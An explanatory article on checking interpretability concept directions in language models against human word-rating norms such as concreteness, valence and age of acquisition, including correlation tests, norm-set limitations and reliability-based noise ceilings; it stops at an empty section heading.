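# Checking concept directions in language models against human word ratings

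## How can human word ratings test a direction inside a language model?

A language model turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, often report that a concept such as pleasantness or danger corresponds to one direction in the space of those lists. For more than half a century, psychologists have asked people to rate words for much the same properties, so researchers can use the ratings to check these claims. If a direction stands for danger, words that people rate as dangerous should lie further along it than words they rate as safe.

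### Norm sets

A norm set is a published table of human ratings, usually averaged over raters, for many words on one or more properties. ("Norm" here means the typical answer in a group, not a moral rule.) Common properties are concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can experience through the senses or actions), valence (how pleasant a word makes people feel), arousal (how stirring it is) and age of acquisition (the age at which people learn it). Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, screened 3,056 articles for such tables, added entries from two older collections and ended up with 292 norms. Some of these, such as word frequencies, are counts from text rather than ratings, so a direction that matches them is no evidence about human judgement.

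*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) draws on a survey of 1,750 people, recruited online and roughly representative of the US population. The survey covered 360 words and 40 scales with opposite ends, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise. Each respondent rated a portion of the 14,400 combinations of word and scale, and on average 24 people rated each combination. Averaging their answers gives one number per word and scale. The format goes back to the "semantic differential" of the 1950s, in which people rated words between poles such as warm and cold.

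### Vectors, layers and directions

A vector is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which changes them based on the surrounding text. Gemma 2 27B, an openly available Google model, has 46 layers, and its vectors have 4,608 entries. A word therefore has a different vector at every layer and in every sentence, whereas static word embeddings, an older technology, store a single vector per word.

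A concept direction is a vector $d$ in a model's embedding or activation space (activations are the vectors the model computes as it processes a text) that someone says stands for a concept. The projection of a word measures how far its vector $x_w$ extends along that direction:

$$p(w)=\frac{x_w\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and $\lVert d\rVert$ is the length of $d$. Kozlowski and colleagues also divide by the length of $x_w$, which gives the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

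The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all features of their input as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be a feature it doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and evaluation data for every claim, and whether the information is merely present or the model uses it. A norm set supplies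 the feature, which its scale defines, and the evaluation data, which is its word list.

### Four ways to obtain a direction

The simplest method starts from seed words, opposite pairs such as kind and cruel. Subtracting the vector for *cruel* from the vector for *kind* leaves an arrow that points from one to the other. With $N$ pairs, Kozlowski and colleagues scale each difference to length one and take the mean:

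$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\rVert}$$

Here $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the vectors of the two words in pair $j$. Kozlowski and colleagues use ten pairs per scale, and using several makes sense because different pairs give different directions. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built a size direction in GloVe, a static embedding, from all nine vector differences between *large, big, huge* and *small, little, tiny*. Across the features they studied, the angle between a single difference and the mean of the other eight averaged about 57 degrees, where 0 would be full agreement and 90 none.

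A second method replaces words with texts. One runs the model on a set $T^{+}$ of texts that express the concept and a contrasting set $T^{-}$, records the activations $h_\ell(t)$ at layer $\ell$, and subtracts the means:

$$d=\frac{1}{|T^{+}|}\sum_{t\in T^{+}}h_\ell(t)-\frac{1}{|T^{-}|}\sum_{t\in T^{-}}h_\ell(t)$$

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across emotions to get one vector per emotion.

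Ratings themselves can also produce a direction. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a label or rating from a model's internal vectors. In the usual variant, ridge regression, one looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\left(y_i-b-w\cdot x_i\right)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the human rating of word $i$ and $x_i$ its vector. The weight vector $w$ is the direction. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small, and without it the method would break down: several models that Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed have vectors of 5,120 entries, while each fit had only 3,200 words to learn from. With more weights than words, a probe can reproduce almost any list of ratings exactly, including a meaningless one.

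Principal component analysis involves no concept in advance. Given a collection of vectors, it finds the direction along which they vary most,

$$d_1=\underset{\lVert d\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}_i\left(x_i\cdot d\right)$$

then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The researcher has to work out afterwards what each component stands for. Even its sign is arbitrary, so "pleasant" may come out at either end. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B and fixed the signs before any comparison with human ratings, using anchor words such as *cheerful* and *miserable*.

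### Why the name needs a check from outside

Each of these methods can produce a direction with the wrong name. Seed words can do so because the concepts they represent overlap. People who call something kind tend to call it soft too, and much of the difference between *kind* and *cruel* is the difference between good and bad. The same overlap exists inside models. Kozlowski and colleagues found cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3 for many pairs of their 28 directions in Gemma 3 12B. When they moved the vector for *winter* towards the beautiful end of a beautiful–ugly direction, the model also associated winter more with kindness. A "kindness" direction may therefore mostly represent general approval, and its seed words would fit it equally well in either case.

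Directions derived from texts can also reflect other things the texts have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their raw vectors. To reduce this, they took the main components of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to account for half the variance there, and removed them from the vectors. They think some contamination probably remains.

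Researchers usually check a direction's name by looking at the passages or tokens that score highest on it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this too, and found, for example, that their "desperate" vector raises the probability of *urgent* and *bankrupt*. This gives the name some support, but Hollowell found that at least 52% of the Gemma vectors peak on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even in documents containing the emotion word itself, the peak falls on that word only 6.1% of the time. Top examples also come from one end of the scale, so they don't show whether the direction orders the hundreds of words in the middle sensibly. A norm set has a rating for each of those words, from people who had no part in naming the direction.

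### The correlation test

The first step is to remove any rated word that was used to build the direction. *Kind* will score high on a direction built from *kind*, so its score can't show whether the direction captures the concept.

Each remaining word then needs a vector from the layer where the researcher found the direction. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 of their 360 words because the models split them into several tokens, while Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the token vectors. They also compared three settings for a word: alone, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and averaged over 50 sentences of web text. Their probes recovered all 58 norms better when the word had a context, so a poor result for bare words may come from how the words were presented rather than from the model.

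One then projects every word onto the direction and correlates the projections $p_i$ with the ratings $y_i$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A bar over a variable denotes its mean. The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how each measure ranks the words.

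Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's word vectors have two entries, and that *large* is (5, 3) and *small* is (1, 0). The size direction is *large* minus *small*, or (4, 3), which has length 5. If *mouse* is (2, −1), its projection onto this direction is (2 × 4 − 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.

| Word | Vector (invented) | Projection | Size rating, 0–100 (invented) | Danger rating, 0–100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
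| mouse | (2, −1) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| cat | (3, 1) | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 2 | 25 | 45 |
| sheep | (2, 4) | 4 | 35 | 10 |
| horse | (4, 3) | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| whale | (6, 2) | 6 | 100 | 60 |

The Pearson correlation between projection and size is 0.92, and the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Both fall slightly below 1 because the direction puts *cat* above *dog*. Pearson is a little lower because the gap between horse and whale is far larger in people's ratings than in the projections. The projections also correlate with the danger ratings at 0.62, even though those ratings had nothing to do with the direction, because the bigger animals here are mostly the more dangerous ones. Someone who labelled this direction "danger" and checked only the danger ratings would have taken 0.62 as a success, and would have needed the size ratings to find the mistake.

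This form of test comes from work on static word embeddings. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected the names of occupations onto a she–he direction and correlated the projections with crowd ratings. Grand and colleagues extended the approach, which they called semantic projection, to a wide range of things and properties, first in the preprint *Semantic projection* (2018). They ran the test 52 times on GloVe, each time pairing a category of things with a property: animals by size, sports by danger, first names by gender. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items on a slider from 0 to 100. The median Pearson correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.06 when the researchers projected onto one end of the scale without subtracting the opposite end. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for names by gender.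 Because a few extreme items can heavily affect a Pearson correlation, the researchers also counted how often humans and projections agreed on which of two items ranked higher. The median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On both measures, 32 of the 52 pairings did better than chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the items 10,000 times. Raw correlations like these should also be judged against the noise in the ratings, which would keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect direction.

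### Target, held-out test and independent test

Papers that report a correlation with human ratings can mean quite different things by it, depending on what the ratings did before the test.

Sometimes the direction was fitted to the ratings themselves. A good fit to those same words is then almost worthless as evidence, as the probe with more weights than words shows. Ratings can also influence a direction less visibly. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean vector of negative sentences from that of positive ones, as in the contrasting-texts method, but they chose the sentences by their human scores, taking those at least one standard deviation above or below the average. On EmoBank, a collection of rated English sentences, a direction built from EmoBank's own sentences correlated with the scores at 0.70 (Spearman), while directions built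 from two other collections reached 0.67 and 0.66. The gap is small, but the lower figures are better estimates because the EmoBank scores weren't used to build those directions.

In a held-out test, researchers build a direction from some human ratings and test it against others. Probing studies usually do this by splitting one set of ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff split 4,000 words into five parts, fitted the probe on four and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been the test set. They also subtracted the score of a probe fitted to shuffled ratings, a difference known as selectivity. A good held-out score shows that a linear formula can recover the property from the model's vectors. It is weaker evidence about any particular direction, because that direction was chosen to fit the ratings and may reflect a mixture of correlated properties that happens to predict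 them. Selectivity does little to rule this out, because shuffling the ratings breaks their link to the correlated properties as well as to the right one.

In an independent test, researchers derive the direction from seed words, texts or principal components and use human ratings only afterwards, to check it. Grand and colleagues stress that semantic projection needs human data only for evaluation. Kozlowski and colleagues tested 28 seed-word directions in Gemma 3 models this way and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 over 301 words. Hollowell's first principal component correlated at 0.72 with human pleasantness ratings for 45 emotion words. Such correlations are often lower than a probe can reach, but they are the strongest evidence ratings can offer that a direction is named correctly, because the agreement cannot come from fitting the direction to the ratings. The test can also fail,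 as it did for ranking cities by cost.

Human ratings are an independent test only if they didn't influence earlier choices, such as which layer to use. A researcher who tries all 46 layers and reports the one with the highest correlation has used the ratings to select the layer. Hollowell avoided this by choosing layer 31 beforehand, to match the depth in the original study. Seed words can also compromise independence. The raters in Grand and colleagues' study saw sliders with "small, little or tiny" at one end and "large, big or huge" at the other, the same words that defined the direction. Their answers could therefore show whether GloVe orders animals between those words as people do, but not whether those were the right words for the concept. If the model's training text included the published ratings, choosing seeds and layers carefully doesn't make the test independent.

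## Which rating sets exist, and which words do they leave out?

Unless researchers collect new ratings, they can run the correlation test only on words that people have already rated. Several English norm sets cover tens of thousands of words. But psychologists built most of them for experiments on reading, memory and emotion, and chose the words and phrased the questions to suit. Both choices affect what researchers can conclude from a correlation with a concept direction.

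### The main English sets

The older standard source for concreteness is the MRC Psycholinguistic Database of 1981, which merged ratings from several earlier studies. It covers 4,292 words for concreteness and 8,900 for imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental image. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, considered this too few words for the large word-recognition experiments of the time and collected new ratings in early 2013. They divided 60,099 words and 2,940 two-word expressions, such as *zebra crossing*, among 210 lists. US residents rated the lists on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The scale ran from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and raters entered an N for any word they didn't know well enough to rate. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025),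 which used these ratings to study models' word vectors, gives the examples of *bicycle*, rated 4.89, and *justice*, rated 1.45.

The Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999, contains ratings of valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) for only about a thousand words. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert extended it to 13,915 words in 2013, using much the same method, in which people read a word and rated how they felt on a nine-point scale.

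Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, used best–worst scaling instead of a rating scale for the first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon, which has about 20,000 words. In this method, people see a few words at a time and pick the one with the most of a property and the one with the least. A word's score depends on how often people pick it as one or the other. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, that one person's 7 may be another person's 5.

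The second version added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, this time with a rating scale. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) reports that about eight people rated each new term from −3 to 3. Mohammad rescaled their averages to run from −1 to 1 and put them in one table with the older scores. The lexicon therefore mixes two methods, each used on a different kind of vocabulary. The older part consists largely of frequent words and words from emotion lexicons, while the newer part comes mostly from a list of 62,000 words that earlier researchers had tested for how widely people know them. If a valence direction fits one part better than the other, the cause could be the words or the method, so anyone who uses the lexicon to check a direction should report the two parts separately. *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025) presents the phrases together with ratings for the words in them, and notes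 that many of the new single words have become more common since 2018.

*Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words* (Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert, 2012) provides the largest set of such ratings, covering nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nearly 2,000 people in the US estimated the age at which they had learned each word, according to the documentation supplied with the ratings by Cultural Cartography, a collection of data sets. Dale and O'Rourke instead tested American schoolchildren between the 1950s and 1980 to find out which word meanings they knew.

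Imageability has no set of comparable size. Besides the MRC ratings, the main sources are two sets of 3,000 words each, one of one-syllable words and one of two-syllable words. *Age of acquisition estimates for 3,000 disyllabic words* compares these 6,000 words with three earlier collections and reports overlaps of 3.3%, 20.2% and 20.0%. Pooling the collections gives a longer list, but they share few words that could be used to check whether people used the scales in the same way.

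Two other projects collected ratings of each word on many properties. In *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), each participant rated a list of words on nine scales: the three emotional ones, concreteness, imageability, familiarity, age of acquisition, size and gender association. Size includes abstract size, so *wealth* counts as big and *unique* as small. Because the same people rated a word on every scale, differences between its ratings can't come from differences between groups of raters. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) asked people how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts.

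The table lists the rating sets' sizes and numbers of raters. The figures for ANEW, the 2013 extension and the two imageability sets come from Scott and colleagues' inventory of earlier norms.

| Norm set | Properties | Size | Scale | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC database | concreteness, imageability | 4,292 and 8,900 words | 100–700 | varies by original study |
| Brysbaert concreteness norms | concreteness | 37,058 words, 2,896 two-word expressions | 1–5 | about 25 |
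| ANEW | valence, arousal, dominance | 1,034 words | 1–9 | about 50 |
| Warriner norms | valence, arousal, dominance | 13,915 words | 1–9 | 18–30 for most |
| NRC VAD, version 1 | valence, arousal, dominance | 19,971 terms | comparisons between words | not applicable |
| NRC VAD, version 2 | valence, arousal, dominance | 44,928 words, 10,073 phrases | −1 to 1 | about 8 for new terms |
| Kuperman norms | age of acquisition, estimated | 30,121 words | age in years | 18–22 for most |
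| Dale and O'Rourke | age of acquisition, tested | nearly 44,000 meanings of 31,000 words and phrases | school grade | about 200 children |
| Imageability, one syllable | imageability | 3,000 words | 1–7 | 31 |
| Imageability, two syllables | imageability | 3,000 words | 1–7 | 35 |
| Glasgow Norms | nine properties | 5,553 items | 1–9 for the emotional scales, 1–7 for the rest | about 33 |
| Lancaster norms | six senses, five body parts | 39,707 items | 0–5 | 18–19 |

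### Words that the selection rules exclude

Brysbaert and colleagues kept a word only if at least 85% of its raters knew it. This rule removed more than a third of the list, including many names of little-known animals and plants. The list given to raters had no proper names and left out most inflected forms, so it had *run* but not *runs*. It kept inflected forms that people use mainly as words in their own right (*appalling*) and plurals that are more common than the singular or mean something else (*eyes*, *glasses*).

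These rules make sense for psychologists, who would otherwise pay for a lot of useless ratings. An earlier project took the most frequent entries from four collections of text and had people rate about 10,000 of them for valence. Its list contained *bday*, *b-day* and *birthday* as separate entries, along with hashtags, Dutch words and names of people and cities, and only half of its entries were also in the list that Brysbaert and colleagues used. The messier list has an advantage for testing language models, though, because it is much more like the text they process. A direction that orders dictionary words well might still fail on names, slang and inflected forms, and researchers can't detect this with the standard norm sets.

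Switching to a different set doesn't help much either, because many sets share a word list. The Lancaster norms took their items from the concreteness norms. Most words in the Warriner norms are the most frequent words on the age-of-acquisition list that at least 70% of raters knew, and the first NRC VAD Lexicon included all the Warriner words. For the second version, Mohammad again required that 70% of people know a word and removed common names of people and cities. To test a direction on names or cities, researchers have to collect ratings themselves, as Grand and colleagues did for their 52 pairings.

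The share of people who say they know a word also depends on what they are asked to do with it. In the concreteness study, 90% of raters knew *languidly* well enough to rate it. When Lynott and colleagues asked people from the same website how strongly they experience it through each sense, only 16 out of 35 felt able to answer. Items needed to be known by at least 85% of raters to get on the list, but 7,205 of them fell below that level in the sensory part of the study. The average for such a word comes only from the people who felt sure of its meaning. The published table includes the share of people who knew each item, so a researcher can filter out less familiar words before testing a direction. A file-reading error turned *infinity* into *inf* and *null* into *nan* before the raters saw them, so those ratings are for the altered strings.

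Nearly everyone knows some of the included words, such as *thimble*, *nectarine* and *nightshirt*, even though they are rare in text. Brysbaert and colleagues suggest that people know these words because they come across the objects in daily life, though they don't often talk or write about them. A language model trained only on text lacks this experience. If its projections for these words fit the ratings badly, the direction may still be correctly named, and the training text may just have contained too little about the objects.

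Comparing several properties shrinks the vocabulary further. Hussain and colleagues assembled the psychNorms collection and sorted it into 27 categories, with 703 to 79,671 words per property. For a fair comparison, Tikhomirova and Wulff took the 58 properties with the best coverage, each with more than 4,600 words, and picked 9,966 words to maximize the overlap among them. About half of these words are nouns, and the median word ranks around 9,200th in frequency in American film and television subtitles. A ranking of the 58 properties might change with another vocabulary if some properties are easier to recover for common words than for rare ones.

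Of the 58 properties, 16 are counts from text and 14 measure how fast or how accurately people did a task such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Fewer than half are ratings, and imageability is not among the 17 categories they fall into. Many concepts that researchers might want to find directions for have no large norm set. For example, Scott and colleagues mention that individual studies have rated danger and usefulness, but that these properties aren't widely used.

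### One rating, several senses

Almost all norm sets give a single rating per word, even when the word has several senses. *Device* can mean a piece of equipment or a method, as in a rhetorical device. In older norms that Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *How Polysemy Affects Concreteness Ratings*, cite, people who saw the word alone gave it a mean concreteness of 4.49 out of 7. With the sense spelled out, the equipment scored 5.08 and the method 3.43. If each rater of the bare word had one sense in mind, and a share $q$ of them thought of equipment, then

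$$5.08\,q+3.43\,(1-q)=4.49,$$

which gives $q\approx 0.64$. The estimate is rough, because different people supplied the two sets of ratings, but it illustrates the problem. A rating of 4.49 may describe neither sense, only the proportion in which they came to mind.

Reijnierse and colleagues compared concreteness ratings for the literal and metaphorical senses of 96 nouns. *Growth*, for instance, can refer to a living thing or to an economy. Their 230 American participants saw each noun once, with a definition of one of its senses, and rated its concreteness from 1 to 7. The literal senses averaged 4.96 and the metaphorical ones 3.32. Participants also found the metaphorical senses slightly less familiar, but adjusting for familiarity barely changed the gap. The gap would be smaller for an ordinary sample of words, since these nouns were chosen for their metaphorical uses and some words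 have senses that are equally concrete. *Organ*, for example, gets about the same rating as a body part and as a musical instrument.

Reijnierse and colleagues then compared their results with the Brysbaert norms, which have ratings for 94 of the nouns. For 62 of them, the metaphorical sense was significantly less concrete than the published rating. The literal sense differed significantly from it for only 36, and was more concrete in 28 of those. People who see one of these nouns without context therefore seem to think mostly of its literal sense.

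Raters in different studies can also think of different senses of the same word. Brysbaert and colleagues found that many of the words on which their ratings and the MRC ratings disagreed most were ambiguous. *Can* scored 365 in the MRC database, 44% of the way up its scale, but 4.55 in the new norms, 89% of the way up. The MRC raters presumably thought of the verb and the newer raters of the container. Scott and colleagues suspect that even within one study, the same person might rate *plot* as a story for arousal and as a piece of land for concreteness.

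Language models combine a word's senses differently from human raters. A static embedding has a single vector for *device*, which reflects how often each sense occurs in the training text. Averaging a model's vectors over 50 web sentences, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did in one setting, weights the senses by their frequency on the web. Raters weight them by what occurs to them first, which may favour a literal sense that is rare in writing. In a single sentence, a language model can represent just the sense in use. If it places *device* in "a rhetorical device" low on a concreteness direction, that matches how people understand the word when they know which sense is meant, but a comparison with the human rating of 4.49 would count it as an error.

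The Glasgow Norms help to avoid this problem. They include 379 ambiguous words that one group of people rated without a hint and others rated with a hint in brackets, such as *shell (sea)* and *shell (military)*, making 871 items with hints. A researcher can give a model the same text that the raters saw and check whether the projection changes between senses in the same direction as the ratings. Static embeddings cannot pass this test because their vector for *shell* is the same in both senses.

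Words that a model splits into several tokens cause another mismatch. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped them. This is the cleaner solution, but it mostly excludes rare words, because models tend to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. People tend to learn rare words late, so the rule narrows the range of ages on which one could test an age-of-acquisition direction. The rule also removes nearly every two-word expression. Tikhomirova and Wulff instead averaged the token vectors, which keeps split words but assumes that the average represents the whole word.

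### What the scales measure

A direction can match a set of ratings closely and still have the wrong name if the ratings measure something other than their label suggests. Concreteness is the best-documented case. Brysbaert and colleagues knew that earlier raters had relied too heavily on sight, so they told theirs to consider all five senses as well as actions. They gave the examples of explaining *sweet* by giving someone sugar and *jump* by jumping. These instructions made little difference, as the new ratings correlate at 0.92 with the earlier MRC ratings across 3,935 shared words.

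For 615 words, Brysbaert and colleagues also compared concreteness with separate ratings of how strongly people experience each thing through each sense. The correlation was 0.45 for sight, 0.41 for touch, 0.19 for smell, 0.02 for taste and −0.26 for hearing. *Deafening* got the maximum of 5 for hearing but only 1.41 for concreteness, close to the score for *justice*, and *noisy* scored only 1.69 for concreteness. Brysbaert and colleagues conclude that raters apparently can't take several senses into account at once. They also wonder why *loving* scored 1.73 and *sailing* 4.17, when presumably far more people have experienced loving.

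A direction that matches these ratings may therefore represent "visible and touchable" more than "open to the senses". The Lancaster norms can help distinguish the two, because raters judged each sense separately. If words for sounds score low on the direction, it shares the bias of the concreteness ratings. If they score high, the direction may represent sensory experience better than the ratings do, even though it would correlate less with them. This comparison needs enough words for both sights and sounds, since Lynott and colleagues found that sight is the strongest sense for 74% of their items and hearing for only 11%.

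There is also some doubt whether concreteness is a matter of degree at all. The ratings cluster around two peaks, one for abstract and one for concrete words, and some researchers argue that these are two different kinds of word. This matters for the correlation test, because a direction can score well just by separating the two groups. Suppose that half the words have ratings around 2.2 and half around 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group (invented numbers). A direction that gives every abstract word the same low projection and every concrete word the same high one would then correlate with the ratings at

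$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.7^2}}\approx 0.82,$$

where 1 is half the distance between the two averages. The direction would contain no information about which of two concrete words is more concrete. Computing the correlation separately within each group would reveal this.

The instructions for rating imageability are ambiguous. Paivio, Yuille and Madigan's 1968 version asked how quickly and easily a word arouses a mental image, and explained that an image could be a picture, a sound or another sensory experience. Some raters may have thought only of pictures, and others of any sensation, including feelings inside the body. There is some evidence for both readings. Lynott and colleagues report from earlier work that the ratings lean heavily towards sight. But Paivio and his colleagues noticed that many emotion words scored high on imageability and low on concreteness, which is hard to explain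 if people were only picturing objects. The same gap appears for other words that refer to states of the body.

Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91 across the Glasgow Norms, so a direction that matches one will almost certainly match the other. A test meant to separate them should concentrate on words whose two ratings differ, such as *anger*, *hunger* and *pain*.

Rating sets that share a label may measure different things. In the Warriner norms, dominance is how much in control the reader feels. For the newer NRC ratings, Mohammad asked instead whether a word is associated with power, competence and control, and gave *tyrant* as an example of something negative and strong. Someone who rates their own feeling on reading *tyrant* may well choose the "controlled" end of the scale. Mohammad also told raters to select the answer that most English speakers would agree with, so the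 NRC ratings record beliefs about a shared meaning more than personal reactions. A dominance direction that matches only one set may reflect the difference between the two questions.

Age of acquisition looks more factual than the other properties, but most of its ratings are adults' guesses about their childhood. Hardly anyone remembers learning *table*. Raters may instead judge how easy a word seems and give short, common words a younger age than they should. Dale and O'Rourke avoided this by giving pupils multiple-choice questions with three answers. They assigned each meaning to the school grade at which 67% to 80% of pupils chose correctly. If a share $k$ know the meaning and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is

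$$c=k+\frac{1-k}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{3c-1}{2},$$

which means that roughly 50% to 70% of pupils in that grade knew it. The tests also treat each meaning separately, so they can give different ages for *wrong* as "not right" and as "to treat unfairly".

These data also have weaknesses, since they mostly go up in steps of two grades, start at grade 4, and describe children who went to school decades ago. *Yogurt* was assigned to grade 10 until later researchers added parents' reports of the words their toddlers knew, which moved it to grade 2.

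Tested and estimated ages nevertheless agree well, and the remaining difference supports the suspicion about adults' guesses. Across 18,139 words, the time people need to recognise a word correlates at 0.61 with estimated age and at 0.53 with tested age, so the estimates explain 9.4 percentage points more of the variance. After controlling for word length and frequency, the gap falls to 0.8 points, so most of it came from the estimates' closer ties to those two properties. Evidence from other languages suggests that the guesses don't depend only on length. Łuniewska, Haman and colleagues (2016), in *Ratings of age of acquisition of 299 words across 25 languages*, found that adults put the words in a consistent order across languages, although translations of a word differ in length. But the same topics tend to be common everywhere, so frequency could still explain part of the agreement. Since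 a language model can learn frequency directly from text, a direction that matches adults' estimates should also be checked against tested ages, which are less closely tied to frequency.

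## How high a correlation could a perfect direction reach?

A direction that represented arousal perfectly would still not correlate at 1 with published arousal ratings. Each rating in the Warriner norms averages the answers of about 24 people, and those answers differ so much that another 24 people would produce a noticeably different average. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect direction could be expected to reach given this variation. Without it, nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.60 is low because the direction is poor or because the ratings are noisy.

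### From rating noise to a ceiling

Classical test theory, the standard psychological account of measurement error, treats the average rating $y_i$ of word $i$ as a true value plus an error:

$$y_i=t_i+e_i$$

The true value is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give in answer to the same question. The theory assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true values, so the two variances simply add up. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true differences between words:

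$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose now that a direction is perfect, meaning that its projections equal the true values apart from the unit and the zero point. Because the errors are unrelated to the true values, the covariance of $t$ and $y$ is just the variance of $t$. The correlation between projections and ratings is therefore

$$r_{\max}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(t)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(y)}}=\sqrt{\rho}$$

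Ratings with a reliability of 0.81, for example, have a ceiling of 0.90. The rule holds for the Pearson correlation, and the ceiling for a Spearman correlation is usually close but not identical.

A word's "true" value can still be wrong, because it includes errors that raters share, which don't cancel out however many people take part. If nearly everyone neglects hearing when judging concreteness, a direction can reach the ceiling only if it also gives hearing too little weight. The ceiling is the correlation expected on average, so a direction can exceed it by luck on a short word list. On a long list, a correlation clearly above the ceiling is a warning sign, because the direction may fit the noise in those particular ratings.

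### Estimating reliability

Nobody can observe the true values, but a second panel of the same size can stand in for them by rating the same words. The two panels' averages share only the true values, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. It is $\rho$ rather than $\sqrt{\rho}$ because both sets of averages contain noise, whereas a perfect direction contains none.

Researchers rarely run a study twice. Instead, they split the raters into two random halves, correlate the halves' average ratings, and often repeat this a hundred times or more to average out the luck of the split. The result, the split-half correlation, is the reliability of a panel half the size of the real one. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this. With $k$ times as many raters, the error variance shrinks to $1/k$ of its size, and the reliability becomes

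$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho},\qquad\text{which for } k=2 \text{ is}\qquad \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

In *5956 German affective norms for atmospheres in organizations (GANAiO)*, this step raises the valence figure from a split-half correlation of 0.923 to a corrected reliability of 0.960, and the arousal figure from 0.683 to 0.812.

The formula can also be used to calculate the reliability of half a panel from that of the whole. In a Polish norm set, the *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*, the corrected reliability for arousal is 0.81 for the whole panel but only 0.67 for men alone and for women alone. The smaller number of raters explains nearly all of this drop, because halving any panel with a reliability of 0.81 lowers the reliability to 0.81 / (2 − 0.81) = 0.68.

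A second method, based on the intraclass correlation, starts from the disagreement about each word. If $n_i$ people rate word $i$ and their answers have standard deviation $s_i$, the error variance of their average is $s_i^2/n_i$. This gives

$$\rho\approx 1-\frac{\text{mean of } s_i^2/n_i}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

This version of the intraclass correlation treats a rater's tendency to give high numbers to everything as noise. If the same people rate all the words, that tendency shifts every average equally and doesn't change the correlation, so the estimate can be too low. Other versions remove these differences between raters, but computing them requires the individual answers.

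The choice of method depends on what the researchers published. Split-half correlations need every rater's individual answers. Buechel and Hahn (2018), in *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level*, note that researchers seldom release these answers, though they commonly report the split-half correlation itself. The formula above needs only each word's average, standard deviation and number of raters, which many norm sets include. If only the averages are available, a reader can still correlate them with the averages from another norm set for the words the two share. However, Buechel and Hahn point out that few sets overlap much, and that any difference in instructions or scales also lowers the correlation.

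### Working out the ceilings for the Warriner norms

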